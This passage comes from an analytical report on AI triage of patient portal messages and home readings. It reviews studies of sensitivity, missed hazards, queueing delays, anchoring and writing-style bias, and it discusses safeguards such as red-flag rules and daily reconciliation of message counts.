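| Claude Opus 4.7 with examples | 36 | 21.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 32.1% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with examples | 43 | 26.1% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with examples | 4 | 2.4% | 98.0% |

The team had set a target in advance of at least 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity for software working without a clinician. No configuration reached it, nor did any of 217 combinations of tools or 156 two-step arrangements in which a second tool had to confirm the first. The best balanced combination, which flagged a message when at least three of the thirteen tools did, reached 68.5 percent sensitivity and 57.5 percent specificity. The target itself is fairly lenient, since software that only just met it would miss 16.5 hazardous messages in every 1,000 messages screened.

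The controller set for sensitivity instead had low sensitivity and caught only four hazards. The team had chosen its threshold, the score above which it flags a message, using other messages from the same project. A threshold that works on one set of messages can evidently fail on another.

Basu and colleagues' second target, for software whose flags a clinician reviews, required only a sensitivity of at least 80 percent. The logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weights for the words in a message, met this target with a different threshold. It caught 85.5 percent of the hazards, but it flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages and still missed 12 hazardous ones.

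A clinic that picked 729 of 1,000 messages at random would do nearly as well as the screen. It would catch about 73 percent of the hazards, or about ten fewer hazards per 1,000 messages. The 271 messages that the screen leaves unflagged still contain 12 hazards, a rate of 4.4 percent, which is a little over half the rate in the whole set. Given one hazardous and one harmless message chosen at random, the best of the tools that produce a score ranks the hazardous one higher only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

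The screen may perform worse than these results suggest. Basu and colleagues state that they fixed all thresholds before the test, but they also describe choosing this one by comparing the results of different thresholds on the test messages. Choosing a threshold this way tends to make the results look better than they would on new messages.

It is odd, though, that the physicians agreed so well with each other, yet no software could predict their labels much better than chance. Perhaps the physicians recognised danger in phrasing that the tools could not interpret. Or perhaps their labelling rules counted some messages as hazardous that most clinicians would consider harmless, in which case the tools are better than the table suggests. Gemini caught so few hazardous messages (three out of 165) that the prompt or the output format may be partly responsible for this.

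Most of the authors work at Waymark, a company that serves Medicaid patients, but the results are unfavourable to the network's own system, so a bias towards it seems unlikely. The patients were also unusual in that they visited emergency departments about four times as often as adults on Medicaid nationally.

### When is a message worth flagging?

Whether 12 misses are too many depends on how much worse a miss is than a wasted review. Let p be the probability that a message is urgent, c the loss from reviewing a non-urgent message, and m the loss from missing an urgent one.

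If the agent flags the message, the expected waste is (1 − p) × c. If it doesn't, the expected harm is p × m. Flagging is the better choice when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

p > c / (c + m).

If a miss were as bad as a needless review, the agent should flag messages that are more than 50 percent likely to be urgent. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. A clinic that flags only messages that are probably urgent has therefore set its threshold much too high.

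The same reasoning applies to the 271 messages that the screen left unflagged. Reading them all would mean 259 needless reviews (259c), while leaving them unread would mean 12 misses (12m). Leaving them unread is therefore better only if m is less than 259/12, or about 22, times c. If a needless review takes two minutes, staff would spend about 43 minutes on needless reviews for each additional hazard they found. Most people would probably consider that a good use of a nurse's time if the hazard is an overdose or a heart attack.

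Basu and colleagues designed the controller to count a missed hazard as 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Because that ratio is above 22, their own weighting implies that a clinician should read the unflagged messages too, so the screen saves no reading. It could still help clinicians decide which messages to read first.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, meaning that about five of every 100 messages rated at 5 percent are urgent. The probabilities in this test were visibly off. The language models gave only a yes or a no, which leaves a clinic with no threshold to adjust. The value of c is also not constant, because each extra false alarm makes clinicians a little less attentive to the next one. If staff read the unflagged messages the same afternoon, a miss means a delay of some hours, so m is much smaller than if nobody reads them.

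### Why other studies report better results

A clinic that read only the Medicaid study would probably give up on the idea. Several other studies are much more encouraging.

The largest study comes from the Southern California Permanente Medical Group, part of Kaiser Permanente. The Permanente Federation's *How an AI powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top* explains that the group introduced a Smart Messaging Tool in March 2023, which sorts messages by topic and gives priority to serious cases such as chest pain. The group published its results in *JAMA Network Open*. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports that the study covered more than 3 million messages over two years. The tool was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when patients rated the urgency of their own messages. Clinicians' response time for the most serious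 messages fell from 22 hours to 5.

These figures are impressive, but the 81 percent accuracy doesn't show how many urgent messages the tool missed. The designers chose to accept more false alarms for serious symptoms, which lowers accuracy but may well make the tool safer. Replies came faster, though five hours is still far too long for a message about chest pain, and the software may not explain the improvement. The group had set up a central hub where clinicians answer messages, and more staff would speed up replies with or without the software.

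*Natural language processing (NLP) model sped up patient message management* (Xi, 2025) summarises a study by Anderson and colleagues that compared staff whose messages came with automatic labels with staff whose messages did not. Staff with the labels responded to new messages and finished conversations faster, and the comparison gives some reason to credit the software. Faster handling is a real benefit when the labels are correct, but we can learn little from it about the messages that the software mislabels.

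Another encouraging result comes from cancer care at the same Californian medical group. At the April meeting of the American Association for Cancer Research, Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026) presented *Large language model-based triage of Hematology/Oncology patient messages*. The model they tested had a sensitivity of 97.6 percent and a specificity of 84.5 percent for urgent messages from patients with blood cancers. "Urgent" meant symptoms that a clinician should review within 24 to 48 hours. The model processed 10,683 messages, of which 433 were labeled urgent.

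These numbers are hard to reconcile. With a specificity of 84.5 percent, the model would have wrongly flagged more than 1,500 routine messages, far more than 433. The percentages exactly fit a test sample of 100 messages, with 50 that the model flagged, of which 41 were urgent, and 50 that it did not flag, of which one was urgent. This is a reconstruction, because Nguyen and colleagues describe the sample only as "stratified". If it is right, and if the model flagged 433 messages, the sample contained far too many flagged messages to give a fair estimate of sensitivity.

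If the sample's rates held across the full set, the agent would have caught about 355 urgent messages (82 percent of the 433 it flagged) and missed about 205 (2 percent of the 10,250 it did not flag), giving a sensitivity of about 63 percent. But the 2 percent comes from a single miss among 50 unflagged messages, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 25 percent to nearly 100.

The third encouraging study compares models that run on a technology company's servers with models that a hospital can run on its own computers, which keeps patients' messages inside the hospital. *LLMs Triage Urgent Patient Portal Messages Match Cloud Performance* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. The preprint, *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening* (Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues), describes 503 messages that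 patients sent to an epilepsy clinic between 2016 and 2020. Five epilepsy specialists labelled each message. On the 384 messages where all five specialists agreed, five of the six models caught every urgent message.

The paper concludes that such systems can rule out urgent messages "without missing a single true urgent case", but the confidence intervals imply that only about 13 of the 384 messages were urgent, and these were the clearest cases. When the researchers counted a message as urgent if at least three specialists thought it was, about 60 qualified, and the models' sensitivity ranged from 57 to 98 percent.

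GPT-5 did best, catching 98 percent of the 60 urgent messages and missing about one. Its specificity was 79 percent, and it flagged about 31 percent of all messages. This was far better than any result in the Medicaid study. Llama 4 Scout, the best of the local models, caught 82 percent with a specificity of 88 percent, so a hospital that wanted to keep its data in-house would have missed roughly ten more urgent messages.

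The messages and the labels are more likely causes of the gap than a newer model, because GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.5, which caught only 32 percent of the Medicaid hazards. Patients of an epilepsy clinic share one disease with fairly predictable dangers, such as a new seizure or a reaction to a drug, while the Medicaid messages could concern anything from pregnancy to drug use to dangers in the home. Moura Junior and colleagues also used only the first message in each conversation, which leaves out vague replies like "Still no better."

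Basu and colleagues left out messages that were purely about appointments, bills or refills, which lowered the measured specificity because these are the easiest to recognise as routine. If a clinic received one such administrative message for every clinical one, and the screen flagged none of the administrative ones, its specificity would rise from 28 to 66 percent without any improvement in how it handled symptoms. A working clinic would also have to separate out the administrative messages before screening, and that step could lose urgent ones.

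Basu and colleagues attribute the poor results largely to the way their patients write. The patients' messages had a lower reading level than 41 cases that physicians wrote for comparison, and 59 percent of the messages contained colloquial expressions, compared with 20 percent of the physicians' cases. This can only be part of the explanation, because abbreviations and unstated context, which should also confuse software, were less common in the patients' messages. Another possible explanation is that the physicians' cases were closer to textbook descriptions of an emergency.

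Results from small studies can look even better. Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on messages from a health system in Illinois and reached 97.5 percent accuracy in classifying urgency. They had 280 messages in total and did not report sensitivity, so the model could have missed several emergencies despite its high accuracy.

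None of these studies establishes how many urgent messages people miss when they sort an inbox without software. Basu and colleagues list that comparison as future work. People don't read messages neutrally. In August 2026, Medical Economics reported on an analysis of 3.6 million portal messages in which doctors themselves replied to 38.7 percent of messages that opened with their last name and 25.7 percent of those with no greeting. Somebody else may have answered the others, but a greeting has nothing to do with how ill a patient is. An agent with a sensitivity of 80 percent might miss more urgent messages than a careful nurse but fewer than a tired doctor who works from top to bottom.

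### Newer models

Language models have improved quickly, and models newer than those in the Medicaid study are already in use. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi 3.0, on 50 written cases of urological emergencies, some with misleading clues. The test included no messages from real patients.

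Performance on test cases written by physicians is a poor guide to performance on real messages. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, given labelled examples to consult, both caught all 27 hazards in the 41 cases that physicians wrote for Basu and colleagues. On real messages, the same configurations caught only 22 and 26 percent of hazards. The examples improved performance on the written cases but worsened it on the real messages. If older models can already catch every hazard in written cases, a newer model's high score on them is no evidence that it can reliably catch hazards in real messages.

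The models make dangerous mistakes even on questions that researchers write themselves. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about lung and breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three models rated some cases as less urgent than they were and missed warning signs, particularly in acute cases. The newest models may well do much better on messages like those in the Medicaid study, but a clinic would need to test them on real messages to find out.

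### Safeguards against missed messages

The oldest safeguard is a fixed list of red flags. If a message contains "chest pain" or "can't breathe", ordinary software sends it straight to a nurse, regardless of the language model's output. These rules behave the same way every time, and a clinic can check them in an afternoon, but they catch few urgent messages. The rules in the Medicaid study found 10 of the 165 hazards, because patients rarely use the expected words. For example, a patient with heart failure may write that he now sleeps in an armchair without mentioning that he is breathless when he lies down.

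The rules are still worth having because they leave few messages to check. They flagged only 21 messages per 1,000, and about a quarter of those were hazardous. They also catch hazards that some of the other tools miss. The network's hazard classifier found 11 hazards, only two of which the rules had found, so together they would have caught 19. But the rules can't show that the messages they don't flag are safe.

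Rules can help more with messages that the agent cannot read properly. A clinic can require that a person review any message that has an unopened attachment, is in an unfamiliar language or has no label. Under this rule, the message from the man with the swollen calf would have gone to a person at the second step, even though the software could not interpret the photo. The VA's old record system worked on the same principle when it rejected an order that it could not deliver.

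Every item should also have a deadline and an owner, who is a named person on duty. If the owner has not opened the message in time, the software passes it to a deputy. When the surgeon is on holiday, the patient then waits perhaps half an hour instead of two weeks. Nobody owned the VA's unknown queue at first, and one VA physician wrote, "We have never in our careers used a system that generated unmanned queues." Deadlines need to suit the urgency, but an urgent message that the agent calls routine will get a routine deadline.

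In a daily reconciliation, staff check for lost messages by comparing the number that arrived with the number that somebody has answered, assigned or closed. If 412 arrived and the clinic can account for 405, someone has to find the other seven before going home. The count of arrivals has to come from the portal, because the agent's own log would omit messages in any folder the agent cannot open, and the totals would match despite the missing messages.

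The VA introduced something similar once it knew about the queue. A Cerner employee sent the hospital a daily list of stuck orders, and staff cancelled and re-entered each one. This was slow, and the 522 orders in June 2022 show that a list helps only if people have time to clear it. Reconciliation also cannot find a message that the agent read and wrongly filed as routine, because that message counts as handled. To find those, someone has to read a sample of the unflagged messages.

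The last safeguard is to run several models and send a message to a clinician when they disagree. Basu and colleagues tested a version in which a clinician reviews any message that at least two of thirteen tools flag. It caught 93.9 percent of hazards, missing 5 per 1,000 messages. But it sent 878 of every 1,000 messages to the clinician, and choosing 878 at random would have caught about 88 percent of hazards. Of the messages it didn't send, 4.1 percent were hazardous.

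This version barely tested disagreement, because two of the thirteen tools each flagged more than 90 percent of all messages. Those two both flagged 1,680 of the 1,756 messages that went to review, and the other eleven tools added only 76. The number of flags was more informative than the team's rule based on it. Hazards made up 6 percent of the messages with two or three flags, 13 percent of those with four to six, and 25 percent of those with seven or more.

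Agreement between models is also weak evidence when the models make the same mistakes. In the Medicaid study, Claude flagged almost every message that Gemini flagged, so using both added next to nothing. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested agreement on 300 questions from a public medical website, using four levels of urgency. When two models agreed that a patient could manage at home, they were usually right, but they were not reliable when they agreed that a clinician should look at the message urgently.

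That pattern is useful because a clinic mainly wants to know which messages can safely wait. But 48 percent of the questions in that test needed no clinician. In an inbox where such messages are rarer, the same agreement between two models would be right less often.

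## Messages put in the wrong order

An agent can notice every urgent message and still fail a patient by placing one too far down the list. Someone will eventually open the message, but the delay can harm the patient. The length of the delay depends on how busy the clinic is and how many messages the agent placed ahead.

### What a wrong place in the queue costs

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple way to estimate how long a message will wait. Suppose one nurse handles an inbox of urgent and routine messages that arrive at random times. She takes the oldest urgent message first, takes routine messages only when no urgent ones are waiting, and finishes each message before starting another.

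Let r be the total load, the share of her time that the whole inbox takes up. At r = 0.9, she is busy for 54 minutes of every hour. Let h be the part of that load from items labelled urgent, and let W be the average time she still needs to finish the current item when a new one arrives.

A new urgent item waits for the item in hand, which takes W, and then for the urgent items already in line. If urgent items wait for a time U on average, the urgent work in line amounts to h × U. So U = W + hU, which gives

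U = W / (1 − h).

A new routine item waits for all of that as well. It also waits for the routine items ahead of it and for any urgent items that arrive later and go in front. If its average wait is R, these add (r − h) × R and h × R, or rR together. So R = U + rR, and

R = W / ((1 − h)(1 − r)).

An urgent item that the agent files as routine therefore waits 1/(1 − r) times as long as it should. That is twice as long at r = 0.5 and ten times as long at r = 0.9, so a mistake that does little harm in a quiet clinic can be dangerous in a busy one.

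Over-triage delays real emergencies too, because they queue behind false ones. The table shows waits at r = 0.9 when messages labeled urgent make up a small or large share of the load.

| How the nurse works | Wait if labelled urgent | Wait if labelled routine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oldest first, no labels | 10 W | 10 W |
| Sorted, h = 0.1 | 1.1 W | 11.1 W |
| Sorted, h = 0.7 | 3.3 W | 33.3 W |

Raising h from 0.1 to 0.7 triples the wait for a correctly labelled emergency. If W is three minutes, the wait rises from a little over three minutes to ten. An emergency with the wrong label waits 100 minutes, compared with 30 if the clinic had not sorted its inbox.

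The average wait for urgent items can fall even when some of them wait much longer. If all items take equally long to handle, sorting shortens that average whenever the agent labels a larger share of urgent items urgent than it does of items in general. Almost any agent that does better than guessing meets this condition. If the screen that flagged 729 of every 1,000 Medicaid messages had sorted this queue, the hazardous messages it caught would have waited 2.9 W and those it missed 29 W. So a clinic that reports only a faster average reply to urgent messages may have made a few patients wait far longer than before.

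This model assumes that a nurse is always on duty. Real inboxes go unread overnight and at weekends, so the ratios are a better guide than the figures in minutes.

### Sentinel, an agent that ranks readings from home

In March 2026 Kim and colleagues published a detailed test of Sentinel, an agent that their company, AnsibleHealth, built to offer something like the constant attention of TIM-HF2 at a lower price. Sentinel handles blood pressures, oxygen levels and weights, but does not read patients' messages.

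Sentinel runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and has 21 tools, most of which fetch parts of the patient's record. For every reading, it looked up the patient's details, diagnoses, medications, past encounters and earlier readings. It then decided whether to check other sources, such as clinical notes or records of phone calls. It made about ten tool calls per reading on average, and 14 for those it rated as emergencies. Each reading took about a minute and a half and cost 34 cents.

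The main test used 500 readings from 340 patients, all from one 24-hour period. The patients averaged 70 years old and had a median of 19 recorded conditions. Six clinicians rated the same readings, with three rating each one, and the majority rating served as the correct answer. Kim and colleagues excluded 33 readings for which all three clinicians chose different levels, leaving 467.

| Level | Response due | Clinicians' majority | Sentinel's rating | Both agreed |
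|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emergency | Within 60 minutes | 24 | 56 | 23 |
| Urgent | Within 24 hours | 80 | 88 | 45 |
| Monitor | Within 14 days | 121 | 93 | 53 |
| Not an issue | None | 242 | 230 | 203 |

Sentinel caught 23 of the 24 emergencies. For emergency and urgent readings combined, its sensitivity was 88.5 percent and its specificity 85.7 percent. It overestimated the urgency of 22.5 percent of readings and underestimated the urgency of 8.1 percent.

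These are good results, but the table shows two weaknesses in the ranking. Sentinel more than doubled the size of the top class, the head of the queue. It also put 12 readings that the clinicians wanted someone to act on within a day into the two lowest levels, where the next review would come up to 14 days later or never.

Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel with a fixed rule that raises an alert whenever a reading crosses a set limit. The rule caught 98.1 percent of the readings that needed action within a day, more than Sentinel did, but its specificity was only 59.2 percent. If staff eventually read everything, the readings that needed action would wait an average of 2.3 W under the rule and 2.8 W under Sentinel in the two-class queue at r = 0.9, because each missed reading waits so long. But Sentinel separates emergencies from merely urgent readings, which the rule did not do, and gives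 staff 144 alerts to deal with instead of 250.

In a separate test, Sentinel rated each of 100 other readings five times and gave 83 percent of them the same rating every time. More than half of the ratings were "not an issue", which is probably the easiest level to repeat. Sentinel's ratings were least stable at the "urgent" level, where a change in either direction matters most to the patient.

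Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel with individual clinicians, judging each clinician against the two others who had rated the same reading, whenever those two agreed. By this standard the clinicians caught 24 of 40 emergencies and Sentinel caught 39. But the six clinicians are also authors of the paper, and each had only five to nine emergencies to catch. They worked from prepared summaries, and their median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds. A nurse who had to phone the patient afterwards might well have looked for longer. The three clinicians who rated each reading all chose the same level for only 43 percent of readings, so the standard itself is unreliable.

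Two physicians later re-examined the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority and, after discussion, judged that none was a clear false alarm. They could see Sentinel's reasoning and the earlier votes, which probably biased them towards its ratings. The exercise left out the 38 readings that Sentinel had rated too low, and reviewing those would have been more useful for safety.

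All the readings were historical, and no patient's care depended on Sentinel's ratings during the study. It is not known whether Sentinel would keep anyone out of hospital.

### How much did access to the chart help?

Sentinel did far better than the tools that Basu and colleagues tested on messages alone, and the obvious explanation is that it had access to the record. In one case, an 87-year-old woman with swollen legs sent in a weight of 72.05 kg, and most of the clinicians rated it "not an issue". Sentinel found in her record that she had left hospital the day before, that she took a drug to remove fluid, and that her usual weight was below 69 kg. It rated the reading urgent. Of the two physicians who reviewed the case, one agreed and the other called it an emergency.

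The fixed rule also did far better than the message tools, even though it had no access to diagnoses or notes. Much of Sentinel's advantage must therefore come from the task, because a blood pressure reading is easier to interpret than a sentence like "I've been feeling funny". Adding a language model and a chart to the rule's crude limits raised specificity by 26 points and lowered sensitivity by about 10. Kim and colleagues did not test Sentinel without its tools, so nobody can say how much of that change came from the chart rather than the model.

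*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a consumer chatbot. Each of 30 cases was written in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. The added findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 percent and cut over-triage of patients who could safely stay at home from 95 to 34 percent. They did not improve triage of emergencies, which were under-triaged slightly more often with the findings than without them (56 percent compared with 47), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

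Chart access therefore seems to help mainly by showing that a worrying message is harmless. Fewer false alarms mean a smaller h and a shorter wait for real emergencies. But chart access may not move up urgent messages from the bottom of the list, and a normal blood test in the chart can even lead the agent to put a sick patient's message there.

### Fixing on the first complaint

Patients rarely describe all their symptoms in the first message. A patient may ask about a sore back and mention two replies later that they can't feel one leg. To rank the thread correctly, the agent has to revise its first estimate of how urgent the case is.

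*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September with conversations between triage nurses and emergency patients. Software generated 425 from hospital records, and clinicians wrote 50. Six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated the patient's urgency on a five-level scale at five points in each conversation. The first rating came after four turns, when the patient had stated the main complaint.

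The models did reasonably well when they received the complete record at once, with agreement scores between 0.59 and 0.70. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance, and large errors lower the score more than small ones. The models did much worse in the conversations, and additional turns hardly helped. Removing the opening complaint changed the ratings at every later point until the researchers put it back, while removing later parts made almost no difference.

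The models noticed the later evidence but could not weigh it. When the researchers asked for warning signs in the rest of the conversation, Claude and GPT found them, and found more in the sicker patients. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically to between a half and a sixth of its starting value.

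Three emergency clinicians rated 50 of the same conversations and could choose when to give their rating. They tended to wait for the later turns, and all of them scored at least 0.887, while the best model scored 0.295. In the Sentinel result, clinicians did worse than the agent. The results probably differ because Srirag and colleagues' clinicians followed a conversation until they felt ready to rate it, while AnsibleHealth's glanced at a summary.

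"Anchoring" usually means giving too much weight to whatever comes first, and the evidence for that is mixed. When the researchers moved the opening complaint to the end, the models' final ratings were just as good, so the ratings seem to depend on the complaint wherever it appears. A thread whose stated purpose is harmless poses the same problem for a clinic either way.

The models also put most patients in the second and third levels. An agent that does this leaves the nurse to sort a long list of moderately urgent items herself.

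Patients can also persuade an agent that their case is less urgent than it is. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework that tests triage chatbots with simulated patients, found that the chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy or suspected meningitis in a child. But when the simulated patient played the symptoms down without adding any new facts, the chatbots lowered the urgency and closed the conversation. In tests for a deployment in Kenya, the system kept the urgent rating in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers revised it, it kept the rating in all nine, which suggests that this fault is fairly easy to repair once somebody looks for it.

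### Treating urgency as a detail

An agent can also understand a message well and still treat its urgency as secondary. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) describe such a case in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, drawn from a collection of chatbot mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. A patient with ischaemic heart disease (too little blood reaching the heart muscle) reported occasional chest tightness, poor sleep and restless legs, and asked whether it was all anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety, then listed warning signs and advised emergency care if any occurred.

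Although each part of that answer is defensible on its own, the clinicians judged it a mistake because this patient's chest tightness already called for urgent instructions, and the model gave them only in case something worse happened. In another case, a patient's seizures had increased from about one a month to one or two a week. The model called this a red flag and recommended contacting the neurologist "today or tomorrow", but the clinicians wanted contact the same day or a visit to the emergency department.

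In an inbox, the same habit would lead an agent to summarize a message sensibly but put it in the wrong place. An agent that first decides what a message is about might send the chest-tightness message to the mental health queue and rank it among other questions about anxiety, where it would look moderately important. Rating urgency before topic, and separately from it, would be safer.

These two cases illustrate the fault but don't show how common it is. The paper's main result is that, across the models Mancoridis and Hitzig compared, those that applied medical concepts more consistently also repeated more of the confirmed mistakes. This association is tentative because it rests on about ten models and did not hold within any single one. It is still a good reason not to read Sentinel's 83 percent as a sign of accuracy, because an agent can give the same wrong rating five times.

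### Under-triage by a consumer chatbot

The most widely reported case of under-triage comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They collected 960 responses to 60 written cases, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52 percent, it under-triaged the patient by recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

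That figure rests on only four written cases, two versions each of an asthma attack and of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test on textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, none of the chatbot's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. It had trouble when the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In the asthma case, its response noted that carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but then treated the fact that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences" as reassuring.

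In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) replied that the test had caused much of the problem. They gave five other models an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats, one that required a letter as the answer and one that allowed free text. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in none of the letter attempts and all 25 of the free-text ones. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia. They used language models to score the free-text answers.

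Their objection is strong against using the 52 percent to estimate what happens to consumers, who can ask follow-up questions and read a whole answer. It is much less reassuring for a clinical inbox, because an agent that sorts a queue has to put each message in a category, which is the format that produced the errors. A possible remedy is to have the model write out its advice first and then convert that into a category, though a clinic would need to check that the conversion works.

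Chatbots can still underrate emergencies when they answer in their own words. In July 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer chatbots this way. Of 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 rated four as less urgent than they were, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that, in borderline cases, a remark that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor raised the share of shifted ratings from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. The effect was not significant in clear-cut cases. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, although their summary emphasizes those. There may therefore be some risk that an agent misorders a portal message from a patient whose husband "thinks it's nothing", mostly when the case is borderline.

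### The patient's writing style

Writing style may also affect a message's place in the queue. The main evidence is an August 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* by Mitchell Tang of Columbia University and colleagues. They analyzed 3.6 million portal messages from 511,020 adults at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system where most practices sort messages in a shared pool, and found that doctors replied more often to patients who greeted them by name. Patients got a reply from someone in 77.5 percent of threads, but from the clinician they had written to in only 32 percent.

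Longer messages were also more likely to get a reply from the intended clinician, who answered 49.7 percent of messages with more than 200 words and 21 percent of those with four to 25 words, according to epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026). Messages with question marks or exclamation marks were also answered more often. Messages with the word "please" were answered less often, perhaps because people use it when they ask for refills.

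These habits matter because groups of patients write differently. Black patients were 3.7 percentage points less likely than white patients to hear from the clinician they wrote to. According to Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages* (2026), writing style accounted for 48 percent of that gap and message topic for 5.7 percent. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor Responds* reports that style accounted for 60.5 percent of the gap between patients with a high school education and those with a college degree.

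The study measured who replied, not how urgently anyone treated the message. A quick answer from a nurse can be better than a slow one from a doctor. The researchers also reduced content to 20 topics, so "chest pain since this morning" and "the chest pain I had last year" might count as the same. Longer messages may contain more that a doctor needs to see. Even so, *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages* (Tang, Mishuris and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 39,043 patients, found a similar pattern. It reported that Asian, Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than similar white patients to hear from a doctor and more likely to hear from a nurse, which Tang and colleagues took as a sign of lower priority.

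An agent trained on past routing decisions would very probably inherit the pattern. A model that learns to predict which messages a doctor answered will give weight to the greeting, because the greeting helps it predict. Deleting race and insurance from the training data would not prevent this, since the style would still be in the text. Tang and colleagues give the same warning about AI trained on such data, but they did not test it.

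The risk should be smaller if the model learns from clinicians who judge urgency carefully and independently, although the style of the messages could influence them too. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) trains models to decide which of two patients should come first, using expert labels and data from the health record as well as the messages. Its models ranked patients better than the alternatives it tested. But its test sets include only pairs in which the clinician's response made the order clear. If style influences those responses, a model will score higher on the test by copying them.

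A general-purpose model that only follows a written instruction has not been trained on the clinic's routing decisions. It may still have biases of its own, but there is little evidence about them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race on ChatGPT Health's ratings, but their data were compatible with anything from 8 points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more.

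A clinic can test whether writing style affects how the agent ranks messages. It can take a few hundred real messages, add or remove the greeting, shorten the sentences without changing the symptoms, and see whether the agent moves them up or down the list. Because each message is compared with its own edited version, differences in how ill the patients are cannot explain a change in rank.

### Safeguards against a bad order

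The simplest protection is to limit waiting by raising a message's priority as it ages, so that even one the agent has badly misjudged eventually reaches the top. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* recommends including time in the inbox for this reason, and notes that some health systems require a reply within 72 hours regardless of urgency. A wait that long is fine for a question about vitamins but far too long for a stroke, so the limit does more to prevent neglected messages than missed emergencies. A clinic that wants more protection could have a nurse glance at every routine message within a few hours.

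*Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026) proposes a priority score for crowded Indian outpatient departments. The score caps the value for waiting time at 0.3 and gives it a weight of 0.20, so waiting can add at most 0.06. This cap keeps old routine cases from overtaking new emergencies. But the step from "high" to "critical" urgency adds 0.11, so a critical patient whom the agent wrongly rated as high could not make up the difference by waiting, however long the queue.

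Age limits also make other messages wait longer, because in the simple queue any reordering that shortens some waits lengthens others. Only a lower load shortens the wait for everyone. If the clinic added enough staff time to bring r from 0.9 to 0.8, an urgent message in the routine class would wait about half as long.

Another safeguard is to rank an item again when something new arrives, such as a reply, a test result or a reading from home. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage chatbots for patients, notes that a single snapshot cannot show whether a system updates its advice as the patient discloses more. Given what Srirag and colleagues found, running the agent again on a longer thread may not be enough, so the clinic could also have it rate the newest message separately and keep the higher rating. In case patients play down their symptoms, the clinic could require a nurse's agreement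 before the agent lowers a rating.

All of these rules push ratings upwards, which can make urgent patients wait longer. Gupta and colleagues simulated a hospital session with 368 invented patients and an agent that reassessed the queue every five minutes. The agent increased the number of high-urgency patients from 36 to about 178. These patients waited an average of 52.2 minutes, compared with 1.1 minutes under a fixed set of triage rules and 31.8 minutes in order of arrival. Critical patients waited 7.5 minutes with the agent, 0.9 with the fixed rules and 36.1 in order of arrival.

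Gupta and colleagues describe this as the trade-off for recognising hidden urgency, but the simulation cannot support that because it assumed the escalations were correct. It gave each medium-urgency patient a 3 percent chance of getting worse at every five-minute check, or about 31 percent in an hour, a level of risk found in few outpatient waiting rooms. It also replaced the language model with a statistical imitation. The useful lesson from the formula is that an agent that keeps promoting patients creates a second queue at the top. Re-ranking patients only when new clinical information arrives, rather than on a timer, should slow that queue's growth.

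An agent's reported confidence may help to decide which items a person should rank. *ELICITED* (2026), a test based on health records, looked at severe errors, in which a model gave one of the two lowest urgency levels to a patient whose record had one of the two highest. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made such errors, so a clinic could use low confidence as a trigger for review. Other models did not, so a clinic has to check this for the model it runs. *ELICITED* also found that the models with the most under-triage were not always those with the largest errors. The size of an error matters a great deal in a queue, because an error of one level may cause a delay of an afternoon and an error of three levels a delay of two weeks.

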